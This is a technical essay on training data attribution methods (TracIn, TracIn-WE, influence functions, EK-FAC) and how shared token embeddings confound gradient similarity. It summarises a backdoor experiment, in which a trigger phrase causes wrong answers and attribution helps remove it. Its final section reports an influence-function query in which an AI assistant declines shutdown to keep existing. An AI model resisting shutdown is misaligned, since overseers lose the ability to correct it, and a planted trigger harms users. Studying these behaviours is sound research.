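A training text might be about a chess player called Thistlewood, and a test prompt about a botanist of the same name. If the name is one token and occurs nowhere else in the training data, then in an untied model almost all the training of the token's embedding row comes from the chess text, and leaving that text out would return the row to roughly its random starting values. The overlap is therefore a strong and genuine signal for the removal question. It is poor evidence of a common mechanism, and the objection hardly applies, because the row has had little chance to acquire meaning.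 *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) identified tokens in many popular language models that had rarely or never appeared in training. A tokeniser may well split the name into "Thistle" and "wood", in which case the botanist prompt also shares a row with texts about timber.

The word "the" is at the other extreme. So many examples update its row that leaving one out changes the row very little. Gradient similarity can still be large, because it predicts the effect of one more training step, not of retraining without the example. The overlap can therefore mislead even someone asking about removal. It also gives almost no information about mechanisms, since nearly every pair of texts shares the word.

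The signals that reach such a row can still be informative. Yeh and colleagues compared a sentence with two others that shared no words with it, except for the start and end tokens that every input contains. The similarity from those tokens' rows was 1.15 with the sentence closer in meaning and −0.05 with the other. All three sentences use the same two rows, so the difference must come from the signals. Showing that training caused the difference would require repeating the comparison in an untrained copy of the model.

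Researchers who study grammar in language models have long controlled for shared words. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) trained 75 language models a little further on 20 sentences with one grammatical structure, then measured how much less surprising new sentences became. The new sentences shared only function words and some modifiers with the 20. For all seven structures, the drop was larger for sentences with the same structure than for sentences with the same content words in a different structure, so vocabulary could not explain the difference. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) used a stricter core test, in which the paired sentences shared no content or function words, and examined shared determiners and prepositions separately.

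Similarity caused by word overlap is not an error when the question is how similar the activations are. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found that word overlap dominated sentence similarity both in older models with one fixed vector per word and in newer ones that adjust each vector to its context. Long English sentences with over 91% of their words in common scored as more similar than five-word sentences with just over 60% in common. Those scores describe the activations correctly and mislead only if someone reads them as similarity of meaning.

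A word with two senses is the hardest test for the objection, because its row can be well trained and meaningful. "Pie" is a dessert in English and a foot in Spanish. Kallini and colleagues trained some bilingual models in which the two languages shared only the half of their common tokens whose meanings differed most. Sharing these tokens still helped. Accuracy in Spanish was as high as with full sharing, and accuracy in Arabic was 49.4%, compared with 32.9% with no sharing and 61.3% with full sharing. But the shared rows also made similar activations a misleading sign of common meaning. In the four languages least like English (Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili), tokens with different meanings and a shared row had more similar activations than tokens with similar meanings and separate rows.

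A symbol can also play two roles without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that a trigger phrase caused wrong answers in some contexts but not in others. Ranking training examples by activation similarity wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless examples containing the trigger, compared with 10% for random selection, though this result varied considerably between runs. TracIn, which unlike activation similarity takes account of each example's answer, wrongly flagged 0.1% when applied to the answer's score instead of the loss. Removing the top tenth of the examples in TracIn's ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

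### A network in which no two inputs share a parameter

In all these cases overlap and learning occur together. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a network whose inputs do not overlap. It learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Each item's input $x_i$ is a vector with a single 1 and seven 0s, and the network must produce a vector $y_i$ of 15 features. The network is linear, with 50 hidden units, so its output is $W_2 W_1 x_i$. The hidden vector $h_i = W_1 x_i$ is column $i$ of $W_1$, which serves as an embedding that no other item uses.

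Write $r_i = W_2 h_i - y_i$ for the residual and take half its squared length as the loss. The gradients are

$$\nabla_{W_2}\ell_i = r_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{W_1}\ell_i = (W_2^{\top} r_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

and the inner product for two items is

$$(r_i\cdot r_j)(h_i\cdot h_j) + (W_2^{\top}r_i\cdot W_2^{\top}r_j)(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

For different items, $x_i \cdot x_j = 0$, so the second term vanishes. The remaining term, $(r_i \cdot r_j)(h_i \cdot h_j)$, comes entirely from the second layer, which every item uses.

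Items such as a dog and a cat share features, so their labels still overlap and their residuals are similar from the start. But their hidden vectors are independent and random before training, so the inner product of these vectors averages zero, and so does the gradient similarity. The gradients become systematically similar only after training has aligned the hidden vectors.

A simplified version shows what happens next. Suppose the items form a tree with one feature for each branching point and each item (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15), and the network learns one level completely before starting the next. Until it can tell two items apart, it predicts their group's average for both. The residual products are then:

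| What the network has learned | Dog and cat | Dog and sparrow | Dog and pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What all items have in common | 1.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| Animals from plants | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Mammals from birds | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the hidden factor cancels the similarity on average. In the later rows, items the network cannot yet distinguish have the same hidden vector, so the hidden factor is positive and the table gives the sign of the gradient similarity. Training on the dog first helps the network learn about the sparrow, then hinders it when the network has to separate mammals from birds. The same reversal happens later for the cat.

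Lee and colleagues observed this pattern using influence functions and loss covariances instead of plain gradient products. The dog's influence on the cat was most helpful around epoch 3,000 of 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and most harmful around epoch 6,000. Its influence on the sparrow reversed earlier. The harmful peaks occurred when the items' hidden vectors separated.

Lee and colleagues checked this by leaving out each item in turn, retraining, and comparing the other items' losses throughout training. The losses rose and fell much as the influence estimates did. For the loss covariances, this agreement is partly guaranteed, because the plotted version used the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. An estimate derived algebraically from linear network theory, without that tuning, gave the same pattern. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs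 at a time. Its absence raised the cat's loss most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000.

No other item uses the dog's column of $W_1$, so all these effects passed through the shared layer. They are real influence, but they don't measure how similarly the network treats two items. The dog example harms the network's output for the cat because the network gives the two similar hidden vectors while their labels require different outputs.

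If the dog and the cat share an extra input unit meaning "pet", the confound returns. $x_i \cdot x_j$ becomes 1, which restores the missing term, and both hidden vectors contain the "pet" column, which makes $h_i \cdot h_j$ positive before training. With the tree's features and equally small random weights in both layers, the expected cosine between the untrained gradients rises from zero to about 0.38. Texts do share tokens in Lee and colleagues' language-model experiments, so they leave same-token pairs out of their averages to avoid spuriously high scores.

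### Stating the question first

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that one must say what an estimate is approximating before asking whether it is accurate. He studies systems whose behaviour affects the data they collect next. For these systems, even the question of what removing data would do has two versions, depending on whether the later data stay fixed or change with the system. He gives an example in which the two answers have opposite signs. Li and colleagues ask researchers to specify in advance the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training process that follows.

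Whether overlap in shared-input parameters is signal or confound therefore depends on the question, which should be stated first. If the question is about the effect of removing an example, the score should include the tied row, weighted by how much the example changes it. If the question is about activations, the overlap should be described, but calling the similarity learned requires a comparison with an untrained network. If the question is about a common learned mechanism, overlap is a confound until the two inputs are shown to be similar in some way that the shared symbol cannot explain.

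## How do shared parameters affect gradient similarity?

TracIn, the attribution method of Garima Pruthi and colleagues, adds up gradient products over training checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{c}\eta_c\;\nabla\ell(z;w_c)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';w_c)$$

Here $w_c$ and $\eta_c$ are the parameters and the step size at checkpoint $c$. (Yeh and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the sum, but their worked examples fit the version without it, in which helpful examples score positive.)

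The inner product is a sum over all parameters, so it splits into terms for the embedding table, the output rows and each layer in between. In an untied model, the embedding term is the direct path for shared tokens, and researchers can calculate it exactly. The indirect path is much harder to isolate because it contributes to the other layers' terms, where it mixes with whatever those layers have learned.

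The choice of checkpoints also affects gradient similarity. If training starts from random weights, the similarity at the earliest checkpoints is mostly what an untrained network would show. Many training schedules take their largest steps early, which gives those checkpoints extra weight. Yeh and colleagues used three to five checkpoints at which the loss had not yet levelled off. Most of their experiments fine-tuned models with pretrained embedding rows, so even the first checkpoint was far from an untrained network.

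### What normalising changes

Examples with large losses tend to have long gradients, so they can get extreme scores with almost any other example. When Yeh and colleagues applied TracIn to the last layer of a toxic comment classifier, one training comment ranked among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. The cosine version removes this effect, but its score no longer predicts how much the loss changes.

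Gradient similarity still depends on token overlap after normalising. The numerator is still a sum over shared tokens, so the sign stays the same, and two texts without a common token still get zero from the embedding table. But normalising makes a shared word count more in a text where little else has a large gradient. In the earlier worked example with the "lazy" sentences, the two embedding gradients had an inner product of 1 and lengths of $\sqrt{39}$ and $\sqrt{22}$, which gives a cosine of 0.03. If the second sentence loses the words "by the river" and its other signals stay the same, the inner product is still 1, but the second length falls to $\sqrt{2}$ and the cosine rises to 0.11.

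Normalising doesn't remove the effect of shared labels either, because the earlier bounds on the cosine between residuals hold for any network, trained or not. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) considers a trained classifier that gives the correct class probability $\alpha$ and divides the rest evenly among the other $N-1$ classes. For any $\alpha$, the residual product is $N-1$ times larger in magnitude for a pair with the same label than for a pair with different labels, and dividing by the lengths of the residuals doesn't change that ratio.

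The cosine version is not reliably better in practice either. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on web-search snippets from eight topics after corrupting some of the labels, removed the 20% of training snippets that each method ranked as most suspicious, and retrained. When the wrong labels were random, test accuracy fell from 88.6% to 73.8% with the gradient cosine, but only to 86.5% with the plain gradient product. When the wrong labels were concentrated among similar snippets, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.2% with the cosine and fell to 76.7% with TracIn.

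### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues (2022) consider which parameters to use for TracIn when computing it over the whole network takes too much compute. They recommend the embedding table, where overlap has its most direct effect, but they were not trying to correct for that overlap.

Researchers at the time mostly used the last layer. Yeh and colleagues argued that parameters used by nearly every example give poor scores, because different examples push them in opposite directions. Each push contributes to the scores even if the pushes cancel and the parameter hardly moves. They measured this with a cancellation ratio, which for a group of parameters $W$ is

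$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W\ell(z_i;w_c)\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

The numerator adds up the strength of every training example's push, and the denominator adds up how far the parameters moved between checkpoints.

Biases are the extreme case. Yeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. Excluding the embedding table, the network had 21,222 parameters, 102 of them biases. The cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. In total, the examples pushed slightly harder on the biases than on the weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far.

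To find out whether this harmed the scores, they ran a deletion test. For each test example, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the network, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. AUC-DEL+ is the average change over several numbers of removed examples, and should be strongly negative for a good method. AUC-DEL− is the same measurement after removing the examples ranked as most harmful, and should be positive. Leaving the 102 biases out of TracIn improved AUC-DEL+ from −0.036 to −0.065 and AUC-DEL− from 0.011 to 0.046.

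They then compared layers in the same network, with the biases left out:

| Parameters used | Average cosine between two examples | Cancellation ratio | AUC-DEL+ | AUC-DEL− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer (convolution) | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer (convolution) | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
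| All layers | | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Yeh and colleagues interpret the rising cosines as a sign that later layers contain "shared logic" and earlier layers contain logic more specific to each example. But the embedding table's value is low at least partly because two news stories have few words in common, so most of the nonzero entries in their gradients fall in different rows. The case for using the embedding table alone is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The embedding table beat all the layers together by 0.012 on one measure and lost by 0.001 on the other. The last layer was clearly worse.

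### TracIn-WE

The resulting method, TracIn-WE (for word embeddings), applies TracIn only to the embedding table. Its score is the same sum over shared tokens as in the analysis of untrained networks, so it consists entirely of the direct path. TracIn-WE is a useful test case because every score can be divided into contributions from individual words.

Yeh and colleagues show this with a training comment, labelled harmless, that accuses someone of being "too lazy to fix tags". They score it against two toxic test comments, both of which also contain "lazy" and "end":

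| Shared word | "too lazy to remember anything" | "the lazy days of summer" |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| Total score, all shared words | −9.2 | −3.45 |

Both totals are negative, as expected when the labels differ. In the first pair, "lazy" supplies more than four-fifths of the score. In the second, where the word describes summer days, it contributes about a thirtieth as much, and "end", which belongs to the abusive part of that comment, supplies most of the total. The difference comes from the signals that reach each row. A longer gradient for one test comment could not explain it, because that would scale both words' contributions in the same direction.

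The earlier example of "not", whose row contributed a positive, a negative and a near-zero amount in different contexts, is more controlled. Yeh and colleagues wrote the sentences for this purpose, and the gradient on "not" had about the same length in all of them, so the word was about equally important each time but its gradient pointed in different directions. The negative contribution can be explained without learning, because the label also changed. The small value for "not only" is better evidence that the gradient reflects context, but it is only one example, and layers with random weights would also pass different gradients to the same word in different contexts.

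On the removal question, there is stronger evidence that individual shared words matter. Yeh and colleagues took 40 toxicity predictions that the model got wrong with middling confidence. For each prediction, they took the 200 training comments that TracIn-WE ranked as most harmful, replaced the single most harmful word in each comment with a blank padding token, and retrained the model. This corrected the prediction 70% of the time and lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.02%. When they chose the comments and words using last-layer influence functions instead, retraining corrected the prediction 30% of the time, the same as retraining with no changes. One word per comment therefore accounted for much of the effect.

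TracIn-WE gives a score of zero to texts with no token in common, which also makes it a poor guide to what a network has learned. In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues collected AG News stories that 20 trained models often misclassified and grouped them by a normalised TracIn-WE score, in effect a cosine. One of the clusters they describe was about golf's Ryder Cup, and the words that contributed most to it were "ryder" and "cup". Another was about Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, and the two fragments of the name "PeopleSoft" contributed most. The clusters helped to find labelling mistakes, but the method would have grouped stories by shared names whether or not the network had any concept of a golf tournament.

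### How much of the success is word overlap?

Yeh and colleagues asked whether TracIn-WE worked only because it picked out texts that share words. Their control multiplies the word overlap of two texts by the inner product of their loss gradients at the network's output. They measured overlap with TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight than common ones.

This control is almost the same as the formula for the tiny untrained classifier, in which gradient similarity was label agreement multiplied by word overlap. It differs only in weighting words by rarity, through TF-IDF, and in taking its residuals from a trained model. It uses no embedding vectors, hidden layers or word contexts.

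They also tested a version of TracIn-WE restricted to the start and end tokens. The toxicity results come from a small BERT model fine-tuned on 50,000 comments, with ten retraining runs for each deletion. AUC-DEL+ came out as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Toxic comments | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.013 | −0.021 | 0.006 |
| Word overlap × loss gradients | −0.067 | −0.090 | −0.004 |
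| Start and end tokens only | 0.016 | −0.017 | |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 | −0.166 | −0.198 |

The MNLI result for TracIn-WE uses only the ten tokens with the largest gradients in each text, a shortcut that made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

On toxic comments, the control, which uses word counts and loss gradients, achieved two-thirds of TracIn-WE's effect, far more than the last layer of a trained network did. On AUC-DEL−, the control scored 0.063 and TracIn-WE scored 0.149. A method can therefore do fairly well on a deletion test with hardly any information about what the network has learned. These results don't mean that two-thirds of TracIn-WE's effect comes from overlap and one-third from context, because the control weights words differently and the two methods may select many of the same comments.

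On MNLI, by contrast, the overlap control had almost no effect, while TracIn-WE had its largest effect. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and a single "not" can reverse the answer. Two examples still need a common token to get a nonzero score, but choosing the right examples among those that share one required the signals from the layers above. This is the best evidence in the paper that a sum over shared rows can capture more than token overlap.

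The advantage was smaller in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. On the toxicity task, TracIn-WE scored −0.030, compared with −0.001 for the overlap control and 0.001 for the last layer. Standard deviations for the three methods ranged from 0.014 to 0.020. Some attribution methods now use only word overlap, and Schoenegger and Roth classify them separately from gradient and activation methods.

### Start and end tokens, and texts with few words in common

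Two texts with no words in common can still have a nonzero TracIn-WE score because all texts share the embedding rows of BERT's start and end tokens. As the earlier example of such texts showed, differences in this part of the score come from the signals, not from overlap, though the signals also depend on the labels.

This part of the score is the least affected by word overlap, but it also gave the weakest results in the main experiments. On toxic comments, removing the examples it ranked as most helpful slightly raised the probability of the correct class instead of lowering it. In the "too lazy" pair, the start and end tokens contributed −0.35 of the total score of −9.2.

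To test the channel directly, Yeh and colleagues limited the candidates for each toxic or harmless test comment to the 5,000 training comments, out of 50,000, with the lowest TF-IDF overlap. They also froze the embedding table during training:

| Method, with frozen embeddings | AUC-DEL+ | AUC-DEL− |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.006 | 0.010 |
| Start and end tokens only | −0.008 | 0.015 |
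| TracIn-WE | −0.018 | 0.026 |
| TracIn-WE without common tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 |

TracIn-WE did best, but its advantage disappeared without the common tokens, which here include stop words and punctuation. All the effects are small compared with the −0.100 and 0.149 in the unrestricted experiment.

The embedding table was frozen, so training never updated its rows and no influence could pass through them. TracIn-WE still computed the gradients those rows would have had and used them to compare the signals from the layers above. Its success in this setting is evidence that gradients on common tokens can characterize the whole text, but not that the rows transmit influence.

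In an appendix that reports results without freezing the table of word vectors, every method had the wrong sign on AUC-DEL+ (0.002 for TracIn-WE and 0.001 for the last layer), and removing supposedly harmful examples made the predictions slightly worse. Yeh and colleagues suggest that texts with different words can influence each other only if those words keep similar vectors. If "lazy" and "idle" start with the same vector and the table is frozen, whatever the upper layers learn from one applies to the other. If the table can change, the two vectors may grow apart.

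That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that removing up to 100 low-overlap comments from a training set of 50,000 had no strong effect, in which case no method could have found one. Either way, the result agrees with the bilingual experiments of Kallini and colleagues, in which shared rows transferred a great deal from one set of texts to another.

Yeh and colleagues also tried matching near-synonyms by pairing words whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They describe the results as close to those of TracIn-WE, but the figures in their table are identical to those for start and end tokens alone, which looks like a copying error. When overlap was low and the embedding table was trainable, synonym matching did no better than the other methods.

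### First, middle or last?

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute both the recommendation and the reason for it. They used four language models and eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned each model, scored the training examples against a validation set using different groups of layers, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained.

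The embedding table had the lowest cancellation. Its average ratio in Mistral 7B was 3.5, compared with averages of 15.6 to 20.5 for the other groups. But a low ratio did not predict a useful layer. Across the influence methods, models and ways of combining scores tested, the correlation between cancellation and final test accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant.

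Part of the reason is that most embedding rows are rarely used. If only one training example contains a word, no other example can cancel its update to that word's row, so the ratio is 1 regardless of what the network has learned. The median ratio for individual embedding parameters was about 1. Rows for frequent words can receive large updates in opposite directions, much as biases do. A single ratio for the whole table obscures this difference between rare words like "Thistlewood" and frequent words like "the".

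Cancellation can also be useful. Suppose a text appears twice in the training data, once with the right label and once with the wrong one, and the two copies push a parameter by +1 and −1. The pushes cancel completely, so the ratio is infinite, but the parameter still separates the copies. Against a validation example with a gradient of +1, the correctly labeled copy scores +1 and the other scores −1. Vitel and Chhabra prove more generally that, for a noisy and a clean example, there is a validation point for which adding a high-cancellation parameter widens the gap between their scores. The theorem shows that such parameters aren't always harmful, but it doesn't show how often they help.

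To compare layers, Vitel and Chhabra counted how often each choice beat the alternatives in matched runs. These are the win rates for TracIn:

| Parameters used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding table | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shared rows (TracIn-WE) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shared rows, ten strongest tokens | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
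| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The two papers agree about the last layer but disagree about the first, where the margins are modest. In Llama, the ten strongest tokens won slightly more often than any group of attention layers, and in RoBERTa the embedding table came first. Vitel and Chhabra summarise their findings as favouring middle layers, but in Mistral, TracIn did best with the first quarter of the layers. The evidence for later layers is better with other scores. In Qwen, for example, the gradient cosine had win rates of 0.60 and 0.61 in the second and third quarters, against 0.19 for the embedding table.

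Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The table's first two rows should be identical, because parameter rows that two texts do not share add nothing to an inner product. They differ by 0.08 in Llama and 0.11 in Qwen, presumably because of implementation details. Also, in Llama, no choice of layers or scoring method beat removing examples at random.

The ranking also depends on how one combines the scores. Averaging lets a few validation examples with very large scores dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead had each validation example and layer vote against the training examples it ranks lowest. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's classification head rose from twelfth place to joint first. The last layer's poor reputation may therefore be partly due to the size of its scores rather than a lack of information in its gradients.

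Vitel and Chhabra's results do not simply overturn those of Yeh and colleagues, for two further reasons. First, Vitel and Chhabra froze the embedding table during fine-tuning, so a shared row could not transmit influence, as it apparently could in the main experiments of Yeh and colleagues. Second, finding mislabelled examples is a different task from finding the examples behind one prediction. A wrong label reverses an example's residual, so a score can detect it through label agreement alone. Averaging over 500 validation examples also dilutes the effect of any words a training example shares with one of them.

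Neither task tests learned similarity between inputs. A method can pick out mislabelled reviews without revealing whether the network treats two correctly labelled reviews alike. Detecting wrong labels reveals least about learned similarity when the method uses an example's similarity to itself. Every text overlaps completely with itself, so such a test doesn't show how a score handles overlap between different texts.

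### Choosing and weighting components

Retrieving paraphrases comes closer to testing similarity. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used one language model to paraphrase 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of another, 1.2-billion-parameter model. For each paraphrase, they used the gradient cosine to pick the original from five training examples. These were the examples with the highest word overlap according to BM25, a standard search formula, and always included the original.

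Using the full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time, as did using the embedding table alone. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt. Accuracy fell to 21.8% for the full gradient and 23.1% for the embedding table, compared with 20% for guessing. With 988 queries, the full gradient's result is within about one and a half standard errors of chance.

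One would expect this if the match depended on words. A paraphrase of a long answer keeps its names, numbers and technical terms, often in the same order, while the competing candidates answer different questions. A new answer to the same question keeps far fewer of them. But the new answer may also differ in content, and text that a model has just generated tends to have an unusually low loss, so the drop has more than one possible cause. Choosing distractors by overlap makes the task harder, but they still overlap less than the original does. Ranking the same five candidates by shared words alone would show how much of the 99.3% depends on gradients.

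Choosing components helped somewhat. Hinterleitner and colleagues divided the model into 113 weight matrices and added them one at a time, always taking the one that most improved retrieval. Accuracy on the generated answers peaked at about 36%, which is probably optimistic because the search maximised accuracy on the same queries. Individual matrices did worst in the middle layers, nearly the reverse of Vitel and Chhabra's pattern. Random projection, a common way to compress gradients, reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly with 1% of the numbers, so it saves storage but keeps any overlap in the full gradient.

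*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) tries more directly to reduce the effect of wording. It rewrites validation examples in several ways and favours layers whose gradients are strong and stable across the versions. A rewrite changes which embedding rows an example uses, so the method penalises the embedding table by design. In Llama-2 7B it selected a region of middle layers, and fine-tuning data selected using highly rated layers tended to be better for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Better training data is only an indirect test of whether the method reduces the effect of wording, and stable gradients may still match because two examples share an answer format or label.

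Instead of choosing layers, Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn a weight for each group of parameters:

$$\tau(z,z') = \sum_j \omega_j\;\nabla_j\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_j\ell(z')$$

where $\nabla_j$ is the gradient for group $j$ and $\omega_j \geq 0$ is its weight. No list of truly influential examples exists to learn from, so the procedure uses the method's own rankings. It takes the training examples with the highest scores, adjusts the weights to raise their average relative to the overall size of the scores, and repeats with the new ranking.

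They evaluated the weights by training 100 models on random halves of the data and correlating each model's outputs with those the scores predicted. For a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, the weights raised TracIn's rank correlation from 6.3% to 9.2%. In another test, one extra training step on the 128 highest-scoring examples increased the probability of the target text by 5.6% with the weights and 4.7% without them. Both are improvements for the removal question, though a correlation of 9% leaves most of the variation unexplained.

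The method may not reduce the effect of word overlap because its theory assumes that each group's score is the true influence plus random noise that is independent across groups. Under that assumption, averaging over groups would bring out the influence. But a shared word raises the scores of many groups at once, through the embedding rows and the layers above, so the procedure cannot distinguish overlap from influence. If the initial top examples rank highly because of a common word, the learning can favour groups whose scores match that ranking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the biases of the method they start from.

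## How do shared parameters affect influence functions?

Plain gradient similarity treats a shared row the same whether its word is "the" or a surname that occurs once in the training data. An influence function also applies the inverse Hessian, which in effect divides each gradient product by the curvature of the training loss. A row's curvature tends to grow with the number of examples that use it, so a shared rare word gets more weight than a shared common one.

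### Rare and common words

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each embedding row's curvature is the same in every direction and independent of all other parameters, and that each training example containing the token adds an amount $c$ to it. If $n$ examples contain token $v$, two texts that share the token get a contribution of

$$\frac{\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z')}{nc+\lambda}$$

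where $\lambda$ is the damping. (This leaves out Koh and Liang's minus sign, so a positive value means that $z$ helps.) Let $c = 1$, and compare two tokens that both have a gradient product of 1:

| Weighting | Token in 1 training text | Token in 999 training texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Influence function, damping 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 to 1 |
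| Influence function, damping 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 2 to 1 |
| Inverse document frequency, a million texts | 13.4 | 6.9 | 1.9 to 1 |

Damping makes the Hessian invertible and also controls how much rarity matters. A damping value that looks small can have a large effect because the Hessian is usually defined for the average loss, whereas the formula uses the loss summed over the training set. With a million examples, a damping of 0.001 on the average loss equals a damping of 1,000 on the summed loss.

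The last row of the table is the rarity weighting in TF-IDF, which Yeh and colleagues used in their word-overlap control. It comes from text search, where a rare word says more about which text the user wants. In the version that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a token found in $n$ of $C$ texts has the weight

$$\mathrm{IDF} = \log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right)$$

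The two methods give similar ratios in the table's last two rows, but they soon diverge for more common words because the logarithm in IDF falls much more slowly than $1/n$. Compared with a token that appears in one text, a token that appears in 100,000 of the million texts has about a sixth of the weight under IDF and about a hundredth under the influence function, even with the heavier damping.

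The inverse Hessian's steep weighting is reasonable for estimating the effect of removing a text, since deleting one text changes the row for "Thistlewood" far more than the row for "the". In that use, it corrects a fault of gradient similarity. But it makes the confound worse when the goal is to study learned mechanisms, because it gives the most weight to the rows that training has had the least chance to make meaningful.

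The simplification has several limits. Rows are not independent. If "Thistle" and "wood" always occur together, the training data constrain their combined effect much more than the effect of either row alone. Curvature also differs by direction. In a two-class model, one example curves the loss along only one direction of a row (under the usual approximation to the Hessian), and in every other direction only the damping is left in the denominator. $c$ is not constant either, because an example adds less curvature as the model becomes more confident about it. In a model with tied embeddings, the softmax adds some curvature to every row at every position, whether or not the text contains that row's token.

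### EK-FAC and the parameters it leaves out

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues made influence functions practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works as follows:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible.
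2. Ignore interactions between different weight matrices, so that each has its own block.
3. Within a block, recall that the gradient at one position is $\delta a^{\top}$, the backpropagated signal times the incoming activation. Compute the average of $aa^{\top}$, called $A$, and the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$, called $S$, and combine them as if activations and signals were independent. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, this requires inverting an $M \times M$ and a $P \times P$ matrix instead of one with $MP$ rows.
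4. Keep the directions (eigenvectors) that this gives, but measure the curvature along each one again using whole-sequence gradients.

Without the last step and without damping, two positions in different texts contribute

$$(\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta')\,(a^{\top}A^{-1}a')$$

This is the earlier product of a signal factor and an activation factor, with an inverse matrix inside each. It reproduces the calculation for rare words when applied to an embedding table. The table's input is a vector with a single 1 at the token's ID, so $A$ is a diagonal matrix of token frequencies. The activation factor is then one divided by the token's frequency if the two tokens are the same, and zero otherwise.

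Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence only for the feed-forward layers, and treated the attention weights, embeddings and normalisation parameters as fixed. They say they did this for simplicity, and add that feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. They did not intend the restriction as a correction for shared words.

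Memory is another obstacle, at least for the output layer, where $S$ would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding table's $A$ is just as large, but it is diagonal and needs only one stored number per token. Even so, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still fits EK-FAC only to feed-forward layers.

Grosse and colleagues checked the EK-FAC approximation by comparing its scores with the effect of training on an extra example while penalising changes to the network's parameters and its other outputs. This test measures the effect of a more local change than deleting an example and fully retraining, and it makes sense even if training has not reached a minimum. EK-FAC scores matched the measured effect better than a plain gradient product did on every task.

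In a model with 810 million parameters, the texts that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared tokens with the query, while the plain product's top texts had no noticeable connection with it. So the more accurate method found more shared wording, even though the calculation left out the embedding and output rows.

### Shared wording in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and they scored 512-token training passages by their influence on the completion's probability. For most of the work, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, because preselecting passages with a word-overlap search would have biased the results.

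In one query, an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it wants to continue existing. The smallest model's 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with this text, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it; one was about a failing coalition government. The largest model's top passages shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme, such as a spaceship's computer pleading with its crew. For a query about making paperclips, one of the smallest model's top passages was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, one of its top passages was a legal document about the clips on a lift.

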